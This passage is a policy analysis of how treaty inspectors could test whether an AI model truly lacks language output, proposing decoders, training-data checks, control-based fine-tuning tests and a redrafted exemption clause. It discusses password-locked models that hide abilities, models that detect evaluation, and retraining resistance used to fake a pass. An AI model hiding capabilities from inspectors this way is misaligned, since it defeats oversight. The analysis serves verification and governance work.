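For the first check, the inspector sends instructions, pictures and questions to the controller and records whether it returns any text. The result holds only for the settings tested. DM0, for example, would pass in one of its two modes and fail in the other.

For the second check, the inspector lists every token and marks those that stand for words, letters, speech sounds or code. The number of tokens should match the number of rows in the output head, since extra rows could be leftovers from an earlier vocabulary. The inspector repeats this for every component with its own output head, including any text encoder. This check takes hours and doesn't require a trained model.

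Scher and colleagues' version of the draft treaty could help here, because it allows training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an official whitelist. The whitelist would presumably cover tokenizers, because the draft counts tokenizer methods among the methods used to create frontier models.

The second check would wrongly flag Evo 2, because its vocabulary contains letters that it never learned to use. The check would also miss a model that encodes English in DNA letters, so the inspector has to examine the model's training data as well.

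### What the model learned from

In the third check, the inspector finds out whether the training data contains text in any form, whether the loss trains the network to predict that text, and which weights the training started from.

The draft treaty's reporting rules would give inspectors most of this information. In Scher and colleagues' version, US and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would also have to give written approval for each training run above 10²² FLOP.

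The amount of data is a problem. Suppose the warehouse controller has 10 billion weights. By the usual estimate, its 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP are enough for about 83 trillion tokens. If 0.1% of the documents contain text, a random sample of 3,000 documents misses all of them with a probability of

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

That 0.1% could amount to 83 billion tokens, which is probably enough to teach a network of this size to write. Scanning everything with software would be safer. This is affordable, since the filter in *Deep Ignorance* checked every document for less than 1% of the cost of training.

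The software also has to look for coded text. In the simple DNA code from the previous section, each character takes four bases, and about one character in six is a space. The four-base group for a space would therefore make up about 17% of the groups, compared with 0.4% if all 256 possible groups were equally common. Natural DNA is less even than that, but 17% would still stand out. A developer could hide the pattern with strong encryption, but then the network couldn't learn English from the data either.

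An inspector who relied only on a word search would wrongly flag Evo 2, because its training data contains species names. The loss mask excludes those names, so the model isn't trained to predict them. With LOGOS, an inspector who looked only at the scientific training data could pass the model by mistake, because they would miss the language model it started from.

### Prompts and simple decoders

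For the fourth check, the inspector turns off any output masks and gives the model text, speech and pictures of text. The inspector then applies a list of decoders, fixed in advance, to the model's output. These might include character tables, OCR and speech recognition.

Some codes are easy to break. There are 24 ways to assign two-bit codes to the four DNA bases and four possible starting positions, so a computer has only 96 combinations to try. If the developer also shuffled the table that converts groups of bases into characters, there would be too many possible tables to try one by one, but the inspector could work out the right one from how often each group occurs, as people do with newspaper cryptograms.

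Each component needs its own test, because a text encoder may be able to answer questions that the image generator can't, as in Qwen-Image-2.1.

If the inspector gets the model to answer questions in sentences, the competence claim is false, but failing to get such answers doesn't prove that the claim is true. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes language models fine-tuned to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contains a password. An inspector without the password would wrongly pass such a model.

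*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a similar limit for tests of AI models in general. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and researchers lack evaluation methods that remain reliable when they do. The paper concludes that measured performance can't be definitive evidence and can only give inspectors a reason to investigate further.

### Further training with a control

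The fifth check is the most informative. If the output head has no rows for words, the inspector adds them, then trains a copy of the model on English text and measures how quickly it learns to write.

The password experiments suggest that training a model on demonstrations reveals hidden abilities better than prompting does. Greenblatt reports that a few high-quality demonstrations often fully restored a hidden ability. Training on one hidden ability could also unlock others, even those with different passwords. The method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than any person. An inspector testing for English doesn't have this problem, because there is plenty of good English to train on.

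The risk, as the first section explained, is that enough training teaches any network to write. The draft treaty's unmonitored limit of 10²² FLOP might seem a natural budget for the test, but it is too high. For a model with 10 billion weights, it covers

10²² / (6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or 167 billion. By the same estimate, each language model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train from scratch. The inspector would be giving the controller over 40% of that, so even an honest controller would probably fail.

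The inspector can avoid this by using an untrained network of the same design as a control:

1. Train the control on English text, using at most 10²² FLOP, and record when its writing first reaches an agreed quality.
2. Train the company's controller on half as much of the same text.
3. If the controller reaches the agreed quality, it already had much of the ability.

Suppose the control needs 20 billion tokens. The inspector then gives the controller up to 10 billion, which takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A controller trained only on robot recordings might need 18 billion tokens to reach the agreed quality, so it passes. A controller built from a language model whose word rows the company deleted might need only 50 million, so it fails. At the speed that Scher and colleagues estimate for 16 H100 chips, the second controller would learn to write again in about three minutes. (These token counts are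 invented to illustrate the method, because a limited search found no study that ran this comparison.)

The threshold of one half is somewhat arbitrary. A controller that learned to read English instructions but never to write would probably learn faster than the control, and could fall above or below the threshold. A regulator would have to try the test on models with known training histories before settling on a number.

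Much larger models can be trained on fewer tokens with 10²² FLOP. A model with a trillion weights could be trained on only 1.7 billion, and its control might never reach the agreed quality. The inspector could then train the company's model with the full 10²² FLOP, and the model would fail the test if it learned to write at all.

The test costs much less than the training run it checks. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars. At that rate, the control would cost at most about $10,000, while training the warehouse controller would cost about $5 million.

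A developer could still get a false pass by making the weights hard to retrain. Some of the unlearning methods discussed earlier slow relearning, so a model that can write might appear to learn no faster than the control. The inspector should try several training methods and judge the model by its best result.

### A definition with stated limits

The following definition is a new proposal, not one taken from the literature:

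Whether a model lacks language output is relative to a class of decoders, a limit b on further training and a quality level q. The model lacks language output if no decoder in the class can get text of quality q from it, even after further training within the limit b.

In symbols, let fₐ be the model after some further training a, let D be a decoder and let Q be the score of the resulting text. The model lacks language output if

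Q(D(fₐ)) < q for every D in the class and every a that costs at most b

The budget has to be small enough that the control would also score below q.

An inspector might fill in the three limits as follows:

- The class of decoders contains character tables, OCR and speech recognition. It also contains any complex decoder that meets the conditions in the previous section, such as a decoder for sentence vectors.
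- The budget b is half of what the control needed, or 10²² FLOP if the control never reached the agreed quality.
- The quality level q is at least 30 relevant and grammatical replies to 100 everyday questions that do not appear in the training text. Stock phrases and random words would score well below this.

Work on capability elicitation, which tries to find the most a model can do, contains similar definitions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes elicitation as finding the score a model can reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. It adds that the score can always be improved in some way, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. The control avoids part of this problem, because someone who needs more than b to make the controller write gains little by starting from the controller instead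 of an untrained network.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by a model's average score over a range of questions and prompts. The score must stay significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The paper calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need explicit training. Chameleon's image generation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because restoring it took very little training.

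*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) is closer to the fifth check. Among abilities that a model can adapt to a new task with far less data than its original training used, it separates those that work across the whole task from those that only exploit a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. The inspector's 100 questions should therefore differ in style and subject from the text used for training.

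The definition covers every possible training method, but an inspector can try only a few, so a pass means that the inspector's best attempts to get language out of the model failed.

### How the draft treaty would count later training

A controller that passes the test could later be trained to produce language, so it matters which training limit the treaty applies to it. As worded, the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP covers an exempted controller. But Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that this limit is meant for models that already existed when the treaty took effect. If the treaty were applied as they intended, the controller's later training might fall under the general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP instead.

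This hardly matters for teaching the controller to write, because even the lower limit would allow 1.7 trillion tokens. The larger gap is that neither the definitions nor the article on training requires successive runs to be added together when each stays below the unmonitored limit. A company could do ten runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each taking about six and a half days on 16 H100s, and train the controller on a total of 1.5 trillion tokens in just over two months. The agency might argue that this was one run, but the draft doesn't define where one run ends and the next begins.

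The EU's one-third rule would help little here, because a third of the controller's original training compute is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. However, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the threshold as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment, so a smaller modification could in principle count too.

The treaty agency could close the gap with conditions in the exemption. It could require the company to report any further training, however small, and add up the totals. The draft lets the agency test models after training, but the stated purpose is to decide whether the treaty's thresholds need to change, so an exemption would need its own rule about testing.

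### Three alternatives to an output rule

The best argument for an output rule is still that a developer can declare the outputs before training. Nobody can measure capability until after training, when MIRI warns it might be too late to contain a dangerous model. A developer could also exceed a capability limit by accident, but is unlikely to add word tokens that way. These advantages apply mainly when the rule is read as a limit on the model's vocabulary, which is also the easiest reading to evade.

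Another option is to exempt approved activities, as the draft treaty's carve-outs do. The main advantage is that officials can directly weigh the benefits of a medical tool or a self-driving car. Some American states already regulate AI by use. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that Colorado's law, for example, covers systems that make or substantially influence important decisions in areas such as housing and employment.

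The drawback of a rule based on use is that inspectors have to keep checking what people do with the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rule that doesn't depend on use spares inspectors this work. Knowing the activity may also not be enough to tell whether it is allowed. Scher and colleagues' draft permits research on "robotics for specific tasks", but only if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities, so the inspector would still need to assess capability.

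A third option is to exempt models by the kind of data they learn from. This targets the likely source of broad ability, and inspectors can check the data before training. There are precedents, though they use data type to tighten rules rather than to grant exemptions. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule that prohibits certain investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 10²⁴ if the systems use "primarily biological sequence data". A 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP in general and 10²³ for biological data.

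An exemption for models trained "primarily" on robot data would be dangerous. If "primarily" means more than half, a controller trained on 83 trillion tokens could learn from up to 41 trillion tokens of text, more than the 36 trillion used for Qwen3. A data rule would need to limit the absolute amount of text and cover the data used to train any starting weights. Such a rule would also exclude many useful robots, since RT-2 and NEO-VLA generalised better when their training included web data.

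The last alternative is to measure capability directly, which comes closest to what a drafter cares about and would cover dangerous models that produce no language. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rules would ideally ban dangerous development itself, but that this is intractable for now because the dangers are poorly understood. It proposes verifying the absence of large training runs as a proxy. Inspectors could test a model before its training ends, because the draft treaty lets them request checkpoints and pause training, but their tests could still miss abilities.

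The criteria give different results for models in this reference, assuming that each had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Model | No language output (competence reading) | Approved activity | Training-data domain | Measured capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-2 | not exempt | exempt if robotics is approved | not exempt | probably exempt |
| Evo 2 | very probably exempt | exempt if genetic research is approved | exempt if DNA is an approved domain | depends on tests for biological risks |
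| LOGOS | unknown | exempt if drug research is approved | not exempt if starting weights count | depends on tests for chemical and biological risks |
| English model disguised as a DNA model | not exempt | not exempt if inspectors discover its use | not exempt if inspectors find the code | not exempt if it is broadly capable |

The data rule is the best of the four for decisions made before training, because it gives inspectors evidence about competence while they can still refuse permission. After training, an output rule, interpreted as a rule about competence, can confirm the result. Neither rule would show whether a DNA model is dangerous in its own field.

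### A redrafted exemption

Small changes to a definition can have large effects. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI, give the example of replacing "decisions" with "outputs", which can alter how people interpret, enforce or challenge a law. A one-line exemption might read:

> This limit does not apply to models that cannot output natural language.

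It doesn't specify a reading, a decoder or an amount of further training. A version that does might read:

> A developer may exceed the training limit if nobody can get the model to compose text, speech or computer code, under the following conditions. Before training, the developer declares all outputs, training data, loss functions and starting weights, and inspectors confirm that neither this run nor the training behind the starting weights teaches any component to predict text, speech or code in any encoding. At agreed checkpoints and before release, inspectors test every component with a published list of decoders. The model fails if it reaches quality level q after further training of at most b, which is half the compute an untrained network of the same design needs to reach q, and never more than 10²² FLOP. Inspectors repeat the tests after any further training, after any change to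 the outputs or the list of decoders, and at least once a year. The developer reports all further training, however small, and the agency adds the runs together. If the model fails, the exemption ends, and the developer stops using the model and gives the agency control of all copies.

Without the fifth condition, the company would keep a model it wasn't allowed to train. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, so a company would want to know in advance what happens if its model fails.

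The first condition rules out controllers that start from a vision-language model, including most of the recent ones in this reference. It also rules out using a language model as the text encoder, so the warehouse company would need another way to give instructions. A drafter could allow a separate text encoder whose weights stay fixed if it took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, because it would be legal by itself.

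Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn would probably object to the length of the clause. They argue that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. The redrafted clause uses numbers where possible, but a company could still spend $5 million on training and then fail the test. That risk should be small for a company that meets the first condition honestly, because its network would have had little chance to learn to write.

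The new clause still has gaps. It tests only for language output, so a model that designs toxins or controls weapons could be exempted. It also tests each model alone, so a company could use an exempted model for planning and connect it to a separate language model that produces the language output.

The test also misses what a model can do after it learns to write, because it measures only how fast the model learns. An exempted model might learn English as slowly as an untrained network but already have strong general abilities from training on trillions of tokens of other data. Once it could write, it might be far more capable than a new language model trained on the same text. Evo 2's in-context learning makes this more plausible, though nobody has tested it.

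Finally, the duty to retest works only while the developer controls the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal can't stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications. If the warehouse company published its controller, the agency couldn't retest copies it didn't know about.
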